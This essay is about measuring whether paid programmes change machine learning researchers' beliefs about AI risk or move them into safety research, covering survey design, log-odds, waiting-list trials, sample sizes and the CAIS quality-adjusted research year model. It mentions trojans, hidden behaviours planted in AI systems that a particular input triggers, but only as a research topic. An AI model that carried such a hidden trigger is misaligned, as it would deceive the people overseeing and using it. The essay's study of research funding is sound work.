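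A funder who wants the arguments tested should care more about whether participants understand them than whether they agree, since a sceptic can understand an argument perfectly and still reject it. A funder who wants new research should look for actions, which are harder to fake than opinions but rarer. In 2023, 54% of the researchers AI Impacts asked called one of the main concerns about advanced AI a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Asking participants how many hours they spent on safety research last month is better than asking whether they did anything new.

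When the organisers announce what they will measure, they should name one main outcome. Otherwise they can measure ten things and report only the one that changed.

### Why not ask people whether they changed their minds?

Gates asked interviewees whether the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and Arkose asked participants whether a call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Questions like these need no planning, but people often answer a different question from the one they were asked.

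*Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) gives the example of Roy Moore, who faced allegations of sexual misconduct when he ran for the US Senate in 2017. Pollsters asked Alabama voters whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely. Graham and Coppock think these voters meant that they supported him anyway. When Graham and Coppock compared this type of question with randomised experiments, they found that it exaggerates how much people's views have changed. The exaggeration shrank when people could state their opinion first. The question also gets the direction of a change wrong far more often than the alternative they recommend, as their later *Errata* confirms.

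A researcher who has always worried about AI might tell an interviewer that the conversation had an effect, meaning only that they take the subject seriously. Researchers can't rely on memory to correct this mistake, because people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. If organisers ask the same question before and after the conversation, they can calculate the change themselves instead of asking researchers to judge it.

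Organisers who didn't ask for participants' opinions beforehand can instead ask what they think now, then what they would have thought without the programme. Graham and Coppock tried this on 4,034 Americans in late 2019, during the inquiry into whether Donald Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate the Biden family. People rated their support for impeaching him, then guessed what they would have said if they hadn't known about the Ukraine allegations. About 72% gave the same answer twice, and the average difference was only 0.16 on a seven-point scale. The method still measures people's beliefs about how a programme affected them, which can be wrong.

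### Percentage points and log-odds

Even with good numbers from before and after, the size of a change depends on the scale. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. On a percentage-point scale, these are changes of 0.02 and 5, so the concerned group seems to have moved 250 times as far.

The comparison looks very different in log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

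log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 25% means odds of one to three, or log-odds of −1.10. At 20% the odds are one to four and the log-odds are −1.39, so the concerned group moved by −0.29. The sceptics' log-odds went from −6.91 to −6.72, a move of about +0.18 when calculated from the unrounded values. On this scale the concerned group moved only about 1.6 times as far as the sceptics.

Log-odds are useful because, under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies a person's odds by some factor, which adds a fixed amount to their log-odds wherever they started. For example, evidence that everyone agrees should double the odds of catastrophe would take a sceptic from 0.1% to 0.2% and a worried person from 25% to 40%. Both have responded equally, by 0.69 in log-odds, though the sceptic looks stubborn if the change is measured in percentage points.

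Organisers should also publish changes in percentage points, because these matter for decisions. A fall from 25% to 20% might change what someone thinks is worth paying for, while a rise from 0.10% to 0.12% would change hardly anything.

Log-odds also exaggerate small differences between careless answers at the bottom of the scale. Someone who writes 0.01% in one survey and 0.1% in the next has moved by 2.3, eight times as far as the concerned group, but may have meant "very unlikely" both times. An answer of 0% has no finite log-odds. The organisers can reduce these problems by reporting medians and deciding in advance to treat anything below, say, 0.01% as 0.01%.

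Asking people to choose a range can still miss large changes in sceptics' views. The lowest option in Kestin and Soares's survey was "under 5%". A sceptic who moved from 0.1% to 4% would have ticked the same box both times, even though their odds had risen more than fortyfold.

### What can distort the result

Selection tends to make a programme look more persuasive than it would be for researchers in general. A vague invitation can reduce this bias. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Katja Grace wrote in October 2025, the invitation to its 2023 survey described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts also paid people to answer, sent many reminders and looked up details of people who hadn't replied. About 15% of those it contacted took part, compared with 4% in a similar survey by another team. Women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect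 less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the population, so their lower response rate could not distort the results much.

Organisers can't hide the subject of a month-long programme, but they could begin with a vaguely described paid survey and then invite a random sample of the respondents. They would then know what the people who declined had thought about AI, which the organisers of existing programmes don't appear to know.

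Non-response usually biases results in the same direction, because people who found a programme silly have little reason to answer questions about it six months later. Organisers can pay for the follow-up survey separately and calculate the worst case for anyone who still doesn't answer. Suppose 55% of the participants who reply agree with a statement, compared with 40% of a comparison group, but a tenth of each group is missing. If every missing participant disagrees and every missing member of the comparison group agrees, the difference falls from 15 points to 3.5. With 13% missing from each group the difference disappears, and with 20% missing it reverses. In Field's survey, 22% left before the end.

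To limit demand effects, an outside body should survey participants after the payments have stopped and identify them only by code. It could also test whether participants tailor their answers to whoever is asking. A university known for worrying about AI would send the survey to a random half of them, and a sceptical university would send it to the rest. If the two halves gave different answers, some people would be tailoring theirs.

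A survey on the last day will exaggerate the lasting effect if opinions fade, so organisers need to ask again months later. But by then participants will have seen months of AI news, and some would have changed their minds anyway.

### How far opinions move on their own

The best recent evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the method. In April and May 2026, the institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI would affect society by 2040. The ten-level scale puts credit cards at seven, electricity at eight, agriculture at nine and the rise of humans at ten. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and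 the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Individual forecasts changed more than those averages did. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. About a quarter changed their forecasts considerably, then, with no programme except the monthly surveys. Several participants in a fellowship of the same length could sincerely report changing their minds even if the fellowship had caused none of the changes.

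A forecast of AI's importance doesn't show how dangerous the forecaster thinks it will be. In May and June 2026 the panel also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median expert estimate of 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given a similar event 12%, but this doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the panel consists of different people and the tournament didn't ask anyone to assume a particular speed of progress.

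AI Impacts has repeated its questions about danger for longer, though it drew a new sample each time.

| AI researchers' views | 2023 | 2022 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of such an outcome | 9% | 14% | not given |
| Share who put the chance at 10% or more | 38% | 48% | not given |
| Share who want safety research to have higher priority | 70% | 68% | 49% |
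| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 2060 | 2061 |

The median in the first row has not moved in seven years, but the figures in the other rows have changed enough to mislead anyone running a programme without a comparison group. Support for safety research rose 19 points between 2016 and 2022, and if a programme had been running then, its organisers might have credited it with the rise. The mean estimate of the chance of disaster fell five points between 2022 and 2023, so a programme might have seemed to reassure people. Researchers also came to expect powerful AI 13 years sooner over the same period, so even the direction of the background trend is hard to guess. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results by the end of October 2025.

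### A trial with a waiting list

Organisers can deal with much of this by recruiting more people than they can take at once and drawing lots to decide who starts now and who starts in a year. Everyone still gets a place and a fee. The random draw should make the two groups about equally open to the subject, and both will see the same news during that year.

Before the draw, all applicants should answer a first survey about how large they think the risk is and how much they already know about the arguments. The organisers can then sort similar applicants into blocks and draw lots within each block, so that one group doesn't get most of the sceptics by chance. People who work in the same laboratory should go into the same group. Otherwise those who start early will talk to colleagues who are waiting, and the difference between the groups will shrink.

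The first group then spends perhaps a month on readings that include criticism chosen by critics. An independent body surveys both groups 6 and 12 months after the start, and the waiting group begins only after the second survey. Someone who quits after a week still counts as part of the first group and should still receive the surveys. If the organisers dropped such people from the results, they would be comparing everyone on the waiting list with only the participants who liked the programme enough to stay.

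The waiting-list design has weaknesses. People on the list know they will join the programme later, so they may start reading early, which would make it look less effective, or put off reading until they are paid for it, which would make it look more effective. They also haven't had a month of pay and pleasant company, so the comparison can't separate the effect of these from the effect of the arguments. The organisers could pay a third group to spend a month on some other question about AI, but this would increase the number of participants by half. After a year there is no comparison group, because everyone has started the programme.

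### How many people?

In the 2023 survey, 38% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Suppose, then, that 40% of the waiting group say this after a year, and the organisers want to be able to detect a rise to 55% in the group that took part. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect when there is none. They also want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is

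n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.40 and p₂ is 0.55. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. This works out as 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170 people per group.

The trial therefore needs about 340 answers, or 380 people if a tenth don't reply. If 5% of those invited accepted, which is an upper estimate based on Gates's interviews, the organisers would have to send 7,600 invitations. AI Impacts found contact details for about 20,000 researchers in 2023, so there are enough people to ask, though fewer will agree to spend a month than an hour. Fees of $5,000 for each of the 380 participants would total $1.9 million.

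Most existing studies are much smaller. Only Field's survey had a randomised comparison group, but the same formula can be used to estimate what each of the others could have detected if its organisers had randomly assigned half the participants to a comparison group. These estimates are rough, especially for the smallest study.

| Study | People | Smallest rise from 40% it could reliably have detected |
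|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | 22 | to 89% |
| Harvard talk, 2026 | 89 | to 68% |
| Gates's interviews, 2022 | 97 | to 67% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | 169 | to 61% |
| Arkose's calls, 2023–2025 | 311 | to 56% |

With a small staff, Arkose spoke with almost as many people as a study of its calls would need. If it had made half of them wait for their call, researchers might already know whether such calls work.

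To detect half the rise, from 40% to 47.5%, the organisers would need about 680 people per group, four times as many. They would also need roughly four times as many to detect a 15-point difference between the programme's effect on newcomers and its effect on sceptics.

Adjusting for people's answers to the first survey reduces the number of people needed in each group. If those answers have a correlation of 0.7 with the answers at the end, the adjustment removes about half of the random variation, and the number falls from 170 to about 90. Using everyone's log-odds would probably reduce it further, because a numerical estimate carries more information than a yes or no. A group of 40 people is still too small for anything except a trial run of the procedure.

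### Paying people to follow unfamiliar news

In 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran a fairly similar trial, in which they paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, to watch its rival CNN. Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight* gives their own account of the method. The researchers used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox, and wrote to them about a paid survey. They then asked people which hours they would be willing to spend watching CNN, and randomly assigned only those who were willing to groups, keeping members of the same household together.

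The viewers earned $15 an hour, but only if they passed short quizzes about the programmes. On average they answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, the paid group had 304 people and the comparison group had 459. The paid viewers watched CNN for an average of 5.8 hours a week over nearly four weeks, according to Lempinen (2022) in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*. That comes to about 22 hours each, for a little over $300.

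Three days after the payments stopped, the paid group knew more about what CNN had covered and answered questions about it differently. They were less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes, and more likely to think Fox would ignore a mistake by Trump. But they rated their warmth towards Trump only about three points lower, and the experiment had no detectable effect on how they voted. Their views on climate change and policing hardly changed.

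The viewers probably weren't just trying to please the researchers. If they had been, they might well have praised CNN, the channel they were paid to watch. Instead, they became more critical of Fox but no fonder of CNN.

Lempinen reports that two months later, most of them had gone back to Fox and their opinions had returned almost completely to where they started. Kalla, speaking to the Yale Alumni Magazine, treated the later data as inconclusive. Either way, a survey taken only at the end of September would have greatly overstated the lasting effect.

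An experiment in China found effects that lasted. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a brief from a research centre at Stanford, describes how Yuyu Chen and David Yang randomly assigned 1,400 university students in Beijing to ordinary censored internet or free access to uncensored internet. Free access alone did almost nothing, because students didn't use it to look for politically sensitive news. For four months, Chen and Yang also paid some of the students $2.50 for each quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

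Those students kept reading after the payments ended. According to Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, they spent 3.4 minutes a week more on leading foreign news sites than students who had only been given access, and 23% of the newly exposed students went on to pay for access themselves. Although this was not much extra reading, *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) reports broad and persistent changes in knowledge, beliefs and attitudes over the 18-month study. The American Economic Association says the students became more pessimistic about the economy and more sceptical of the government.

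The two experiments differ in many ways, but it seems especially relevant that the Fox viewers went back to their old source of news, while many of the students kept the new one. A researcher who spends a month on AI risk and then returns to colleagues who never mention it is in much the same position as the Fox viewers. The follow-up surveys should therefore ask what participants have read and whom they have talked to since the programme ended.

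Both experiments also gave people facts they hadn't come across. *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the version of the CNN study published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025, says the theory behind the study is that sustained exposure to new information can overcome people's tendency to defend what they already think. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had heard most of the arguments before, which may be one reason 80 hours changed their views less than 22 hours of television changed those of the Fox viewers. If so, newcomers to AI risk are a better match for these experiments than informed sceptics.

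### Is the new belief any better?

If the trial finds the full rise from 40% to 55%, it can show that the programme changed people's minds, but not that they now have better reasons for what they think. A skilful speaker with a bad argument could produce the same rise, and so could a month among charming people who all agree with one another. The same limitation applies if participants become less worried.

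Organisers can check for some kinds of bad persuasion by having a random half of the participants read the critics first and the other half read them last. The order has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, so if the two halves end up with different estimates, the participants are responding to something other than the strength of the arguments.

Testing understanding is a better way to measure how well-reasoned a belief is. In the adversarial collaboration, both sides could summarise each other's arguments. In a harder test, participants would write the best case for the view they reject. People who hold that view would then judge these essays alongside some by real supporters, without knowing who wrote which. A newly worried researcher who can't write a convincing sceptical essay has probably adopted a conclusion without weighing the objections.

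The organisers could ask both groups to forecast the answers to 20 questions about AI that will be settled within the year, then compare their Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it an 80% chance scores 0.04 and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.64. If the group that started first forecasts better than the group still waiting, the programme has taught its participants something about AI.

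Such questions can go out of date quickly. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median answers were between three and four hours. METR, which runs the test, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

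The results of the 2022 tournament showed that good short-run forecasts don't settle the argument about 2100, but they do help to identify a kind of success that the main outcome wouldn't capture. A sceptic might finish the month with the same estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but forecast AI progress more accurately and write a case for concern that worried researchers think one of them wrote.

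## Measuring research output and value for money

A funder who wants new research has to measure research as well as beliefs. Dividing the cost by the number of papers that participants publish afterwards can overstate value for money. Participants might have written some of those papers anyway, or come to the subject a year later without help, and they may have given up other work to write them.

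Displacement is the loss of whatever would have happened in place of the new work. A researcher who normally publishes three papers a year on image recognition might, after a paid month, publish two on image recognition and one on alignment. The funder can count a new alignment paper, but the researcher's total output hasn't changed. The programme has done good only if the alignment paper is worth more than the image recognition paper it replaced. Participants can also displace other people. Arkose, which ran the free calls with machine learning professionals, acknowledged that many of the safety jobs it was most excited about were already very competitive. If a participant gets one of those jobs, the employer gains only the difference between that person and the runner-up.

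Acceleration means bringing forward work that would have happened later. If a programme leads a researcher to start on alignment in January 2027 instead of January 2028, it has gained one year of work, not a whole career. After Arkose's first 223 calls, 42 people said the call had sped up their involvement by one to three months. If each saved two months and did join the field, together they gained seven years of work. Arkose expected future calls to cost about $1,000 each. At that price, the 223 calls would cost about $32,000 for each year gained. However, Arkose had a grant of $683,000 to last until about mid-2025. If it spent all of that, its 311 calls cost about $2,200 each, including its website and start-up costs.

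### Near misses

The waiting-list trial would deal with all three problems, but many funders will want to choose the best applicants instead of drawing lots. They can still compare applicants they narrowly accepted with those they narrowly rejected. Suppose a funder scores applications out of 100 and supports everyone who gets at least 70. Applicants with 71 and 69 are probably about equally good, so if those with 71 go on to publish more, the funding is the most likely reason. The full version of this method, regression discontinuity, fits one line to the results of applicants below the cut-off and another to those above it, then measures the gap between the two lines at the cut-off.

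*The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) applied the same method to all applications for these grants from 1980 to 2000. Winning a grant led to about one extra publication over the next five years, a 20% increase.

Those figures imply that a winner published about six papers and would have published about five without the grant. A funder that took credit for all six would exaggerate its effect sixfold. At the same ratio, only three of the philosophy fellowship's 18 papers would exist because of the fellowship. The true number may well be higher, because the fellowship had people work full time on particular questions, whereas a training grant mostly helps scientists continue in a career they have already chosen.

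Other grants have had larger effects. Heyard and Hottenrott (2020), in *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination*, matched Swiss researchers who won project grants with rejected applicants with similar backgrounds and similarly rated proposals. The winners published about one extra article a year for the next three years. But much of the money in such grants pays doctoral students and postdocs, so it buys more than the winner's own time. Heyard and Hottenrott also cite American studies in which an extra $1 million for a university produced 10 to 16 more articles, or one for every $62,500 to $100,000. Anyone who claims that a paid-engagement programme produces extra papers for far less should have a good explanation of how it does so.

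Near-miss comparisons are imperfect because rejection can affect people too. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compares young scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed NIH grants. In the first five years, those who missed received an average of $270,000 less each from the NIH, yet 16.1% of their papers became hits, against about 13% for the winners. Rejection may have spurred some of them on, or driven others out of research and left a stronger group behind. Either way, rejected applicants don't show exactly what the winners would have done if nobody had offered a grant.

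### Following the topics

Most funders of paid engagement care more about what participants' papers are about than how many they write. A programme could succeed without adding any papers if participants moved from image recognition to alignment. A funder can detect such a shift by using software like Myers's to compare each researcher's papers from before and after the programme with a description of the target subject.

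Measuring whether grants change what researchers study requires a comparison group. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, studied calls in which the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research invited proposals on subjects it had chosen. Applicants shifted their research towards the subject of the call more than similar scientists who hadn't applied, but rejected applicants shifted about as much as winners. If the foundation had looked only at the winners, it would have seen their research move in the right direction and attributed the change to the grants.

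Mancuso and Broström (2023) offer one explanation in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, an earlier version of the study that covers 21 calls from 2011 to 2018. They suggest that writing a proposal gives scientists new ideas and contacts, which they may pursue even if they don't win the grant. If so, a funder could get some of the benefit by paying researchers to write a short proposal on alignment. The other explanation is that people apply when they are already moving towards a subject, in which case writing the proposal doesn't change what they study. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have fully separated the two explanations.

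The choice of papers to examine also matters. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, a study of Norwegian and Swiss grants by the research institute RoRI, covered everything the grant-holders published before, during and after their grants. Papers that acknowledged a grant for a chosen topic were fairly close to that topic, but the researchers' work as a whole shifted much less, about as much as it did under grants with no set topic. A funder who reads only the papers that acknowledge its grants will therefore tend to overestimate how much researchers have shifted their work.

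Such a funder may also miss benefits. According to Ohio State University's *Federal research funding has positive ripple effects*, the largest increase in papers from American medical research grants came from studies not directly related to the grant, often without the lead researcher as an author. If a professor spends a month on AI risk and two of her students then take up the subject, their papers may not mention the programme.

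### Why small cohorts are a problem

These studies had hundreds or thousands of applicants to compare, whereas a fellowship may have a dozen places. Suppose 12 people win a place, 12 just miss, and the number of papers each person publishes over five years has a standard deviation of about four within each group, since some researchers publish far more than others. With groups this small, the comparison would reliably detect an effect only if the fellowship added between four and five papers per person. Detecting one extra paper, as Jacob and Lefgren did, would require about 250 people in each group.

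Even that is optimistic, because few of the 24 will have been close to the cut-off. The best fellow and the weakest rejected applicant may be very different, and a committee that chooses people for how well they fit together may not have a cut-off at all. One prolific author can also change the result, as Simon Goldstein might have done among the philosophers.

Several programmes could pool their results if they scored applicants in the same way and kept in touch with the ones they rejected. A single programme can at least ask everyone on the shortlist, before announcing its decisions, to write down what they expect to work on for the next two years with and without a place, and later compare those plans with what they did. Applicants may exaggerate how much they need the place, but the programme can tell by how much from what the rejected applicants went on to do.

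### The quality-adjusted research year

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) describes a model that counts quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) instead of papers. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist at peak productivity. The scientist has average ability for a machine learning researcher and works on something as relevant to AI safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems harder to fool).

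In the model's first, simple example, a programme spends $100,000 on 100 researchers, each of whom has a 1% chance of switching from irrelevant work to adversarial robustness for a 60-year career. The expected gain is 0.6 QARYs per person and 60 in total, or 600 per $1 million.

Real researchers differ from one another and don't all work for 60 years, so the full model multiplies several numbers for each participant:

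QARYs = type of researcher × ability × the sum over 60 years of (time spent on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

The benefit is the difference between two calculations, one with the programme and one without it. The second includes the work a participant would have done anyway, so in principle the difference accounts for both displacement and acceleration.

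One programme that CAIS assessed, a workshop at the NeurIPS conference, cost $110,000, mostly in prizes. Some of the prizes went to researchers who added an analysis of existential risk to their papers, which makes the workshop the programme in the model most like paid engagement. The estimate changes a good deal as CAIS adds each set of inputs.

| Inputs included | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
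|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 340 | 3,100 |
| Type of researcher | 710 | 6,500 |
| Ability and relevance | 5,200 | 47,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and time discount | 360 | 3,300 |

The first row uses the 1% chance from the simple case and about 550 participants. In the second row, a professor counts as ten research scientists, and an engineer or PhD student counts as a tenth of a scientist. After graduating, a student counts as about two-thirds of a scientist, based on their chances of getting each kind of research job.

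In the third row, CAIS gives everyone average ability and replaces the 1% chance with an estimate of how far the workshop would shift people's later research. For people already working in AI, this shift takes the place of a probability of entering the field. CAIS gives its fullest calculation of such a shift for another of its programmes, a competition to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI system and triggered by a particular input. It rates research on trojans as ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. It assumes that half of the researchers who entered the competition were already working on trojans and half were doing work with a relevance of 0.1, which gives an average of 5.05. The competition then moves 2% of the less relevant work to trojans, raising the average to 5.15. CAIS believes that the workshop's long-run effect was of a similar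 size, between 0.05 and 0.1.

The last row mostly reflects the time discount. CAIS values research done a year from now 20% less than research done today, so a 60-year career counts for only about four and a half years. Dividing the remaining 360 QARYs by the cost of $0.11 million gives about 3,300 QARYs per million dollars.

For comparison, CAIS imagines paying $500,000 for a research scientist with ten times the average ability to spend a year on trojans instead of something irrelevant. Multiplying ten for ability by ten for relevance gives 100 QARYs, which the discount and other small adjustments reduce to 84. That is about 170 QARYs per million dollars, so the workshop looks nearly 20 times as cost-effective as paying the scientist directly.

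### Which inputs are guesses?

The workshop's cost is recorded, and CAIS roughly estimated attendance. Nearly all the other inputs are judgements. CAIS says that most of its assumptions came from "a short moment of thought", that it then adjusted them to be consistent, and that the models should support decisions without determining them.

Because the model multiplies its inputs, halving the shift in relevance halves the result, from 3,300 to about 1,600. Halving everyone's ability as well reduces it to about 800. Halving the discount rate to 10% a year raises the result. A 60-year career then counts for about nine and a half years, which would roughly double the result if people didn't retire or leave AI.

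There is little agreement on the discount rate. CAIS argues that early work is worth more because someone who joins a field of three people can influence it far more than someone who joins a field of 300. Others think the best safety research will need more advanced AI systems to study. CAIS's introduction to its models shows how much the rate matters. At CAIS's rate, one year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now, when a third-year undergraduate might be finishing a PhD. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year would value it at less than a quarter of a year of that later research. These valuations differ by a factor of 26, which affects whether to fund students or established researchers.

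Relevance could matter even more. CAIS says that choosing between two plausible views about which research is relevant could change the result by a factor of more than 1,000. It also says that asking people who run programmes isn't a robust way to estimate the change in relevance. It recommends that future studies compare participants' research before and after a programme with a control group's, and the Swedish results are a good reason to do so.

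The model's most striking result lacks such evidence. CAIS estimated that a social event at NeurIPS, which cost $5,200, produced 150 QARYs, or 29,000 per million dollars. That is about 170 times as many per dollar as hiring the brilliant scientist. The estimate assumes a very small shift in research for each of several hundred people, many of them professors, at about $15 per person. This was roughly the number who stayed for more than five minutes. Nobody could measure an effect that small, and if a few minutes at a party has no effect on what a professor studies, the correct estimate is close to zero.

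The average can also overstate what extra funding would achieve. CAIS estimated that the workshop would still have produced 250 QARYs with $75,000 less in prizes. By that estimate, the last $75,000 added only 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per million dollars, less than half the workshop's average.

### A programme for 50 researchers

The same steps work for paid engagement. A hypothetical programme might pay 50 machine learning researchers $20,000 each and spend $250,000 on staff, speakers and rooms, for a total of $1.25 million. In this example, each participant counts as one research scientist of average ability whose present work is irrelevant to AI safety. Some of them switch for five years to research as relevant as work on trojans, which scores ten. Myers found that the effects of targeted NIH grants faded after about five years.

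At CAIS's discount rate, five years of research count as about three, so each switch is worth 30 QARYs. The result depends on how many people switch because of the programme.

| | Cautious | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who switch | 1 | 10 |
| QARYs | 30 | 300 |
| QARYs per $1 million | 24 | 240 |

Arkose's figures show why both are believable. When it reported on its first 223 calls, only 12 people had answered its six-month survey, and three of them said they had done research they wouldn't otherwise have done. That is 25% of respondents but about 1% of everyone who had a call, though some of the calls were less than six months old. A paid month might achieve more than a 37-minute call, but the range is still wide.

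The hopeful result is higher than the 170 QARYs per million dollars from paying a scientist directly, and the cautious one is far lower. But CAIS assumed that the scientist had ten times average ability. For a scientist of average ability, like the 50 participants, the figure would be 17, slightly below even the cautious result. Researchers who switch topics also keep their salaries, so the funder doesn't pay for their five years of work. If it had to pay them the same $500,000 a year, even the hopeful programme would produce only about 11 QARYs per million, compared with 12 from paying average scientists who already wanted to do the research over the same five years. Paid engagement is therefore much better value if it recruits people who are free to change topic in their present jobs, such as tenured professors.

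Other assumptions could reduce the hopeful result of 240 per million. If all ten would have switched a year later anyway, the programme gains only the first year of each person's work, and the result falls to about 72. If their old research already had a relevance of two, displacement reduces the result from 240 to 192.

People may also do worse work on an unfamiliar subject. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), a study of biomedical publications, suggests that moving scientists away from familiar topics could make their research less influential. It supports the view that the best way to promote a topic is to fund people already working on it. Machine learning researchers may find it easier to move, but if they did half as well in their new subject, 240 would become 120. This is another reason to offer researchers problems close to their current work.

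A fairly small trial could distinguish the hopeful case from the cautious one. If 20% of participants switched to safety research, compared with 2% of a waiting group, about 44 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference, far fewer than the 170 needed to detect the change in beliefs. The organisers would have to define a switch beforehand, perhaps as spending at least half of one's research time on safety. They would also need someone who doesn't know which group each person was in to check their papers and projects. Otherwise, participants could relabel their old work as safety research and be counted as having switched.

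### What the calculation leaves out

The model gives no credit for criticism that improves the arguments. Suppose one of the 50 participants shows in a month that a popular line of safety research rests on a mistake, and then goes back to image recognition. That participant scores zero, even if 20 other people abandon that research as a result. A funder who pays for criticism should assess it separately, for example by asking researchers on both sides whether it changed what they work on or how they argue.

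CAIS's models also mostly leave out influence on colleagues. CAIS says they ignore diffuse effects and interactions between programmes, and give no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. If a professor stays in her old field but hires two students to work on alignment, a calculation based on her own research misses the main benefit. Giving professors ten times the value of other scientists might allow for some of this, but CAIS would have to say so. Otherwise, someone might add the students' work separately and count it twice.

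A programme can also harm the field's reputation, and Arkose thought its funders might worry about this. It said that a few people had found its calls actively unhelpful. The worked example counts all 40 or 49 participants who don't switch as zero, but one who leaves annoyed and warns a department against the subject should count as negative. If that warning stopped a single colleague from moving to safety for five years, it would cancel the cautious programme's whole benefit.

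The programme could slow AI development or speed it up. The calculation assigns participants' old research a value of zero, but a funder who thinks research that makes AI more powerful is dangerous would assign that research a negative value, and so count each switch away from it as worth more than 30 QARYs. The same funder should subtract value for any participant who responds to the programme by working to make AI more powerful.
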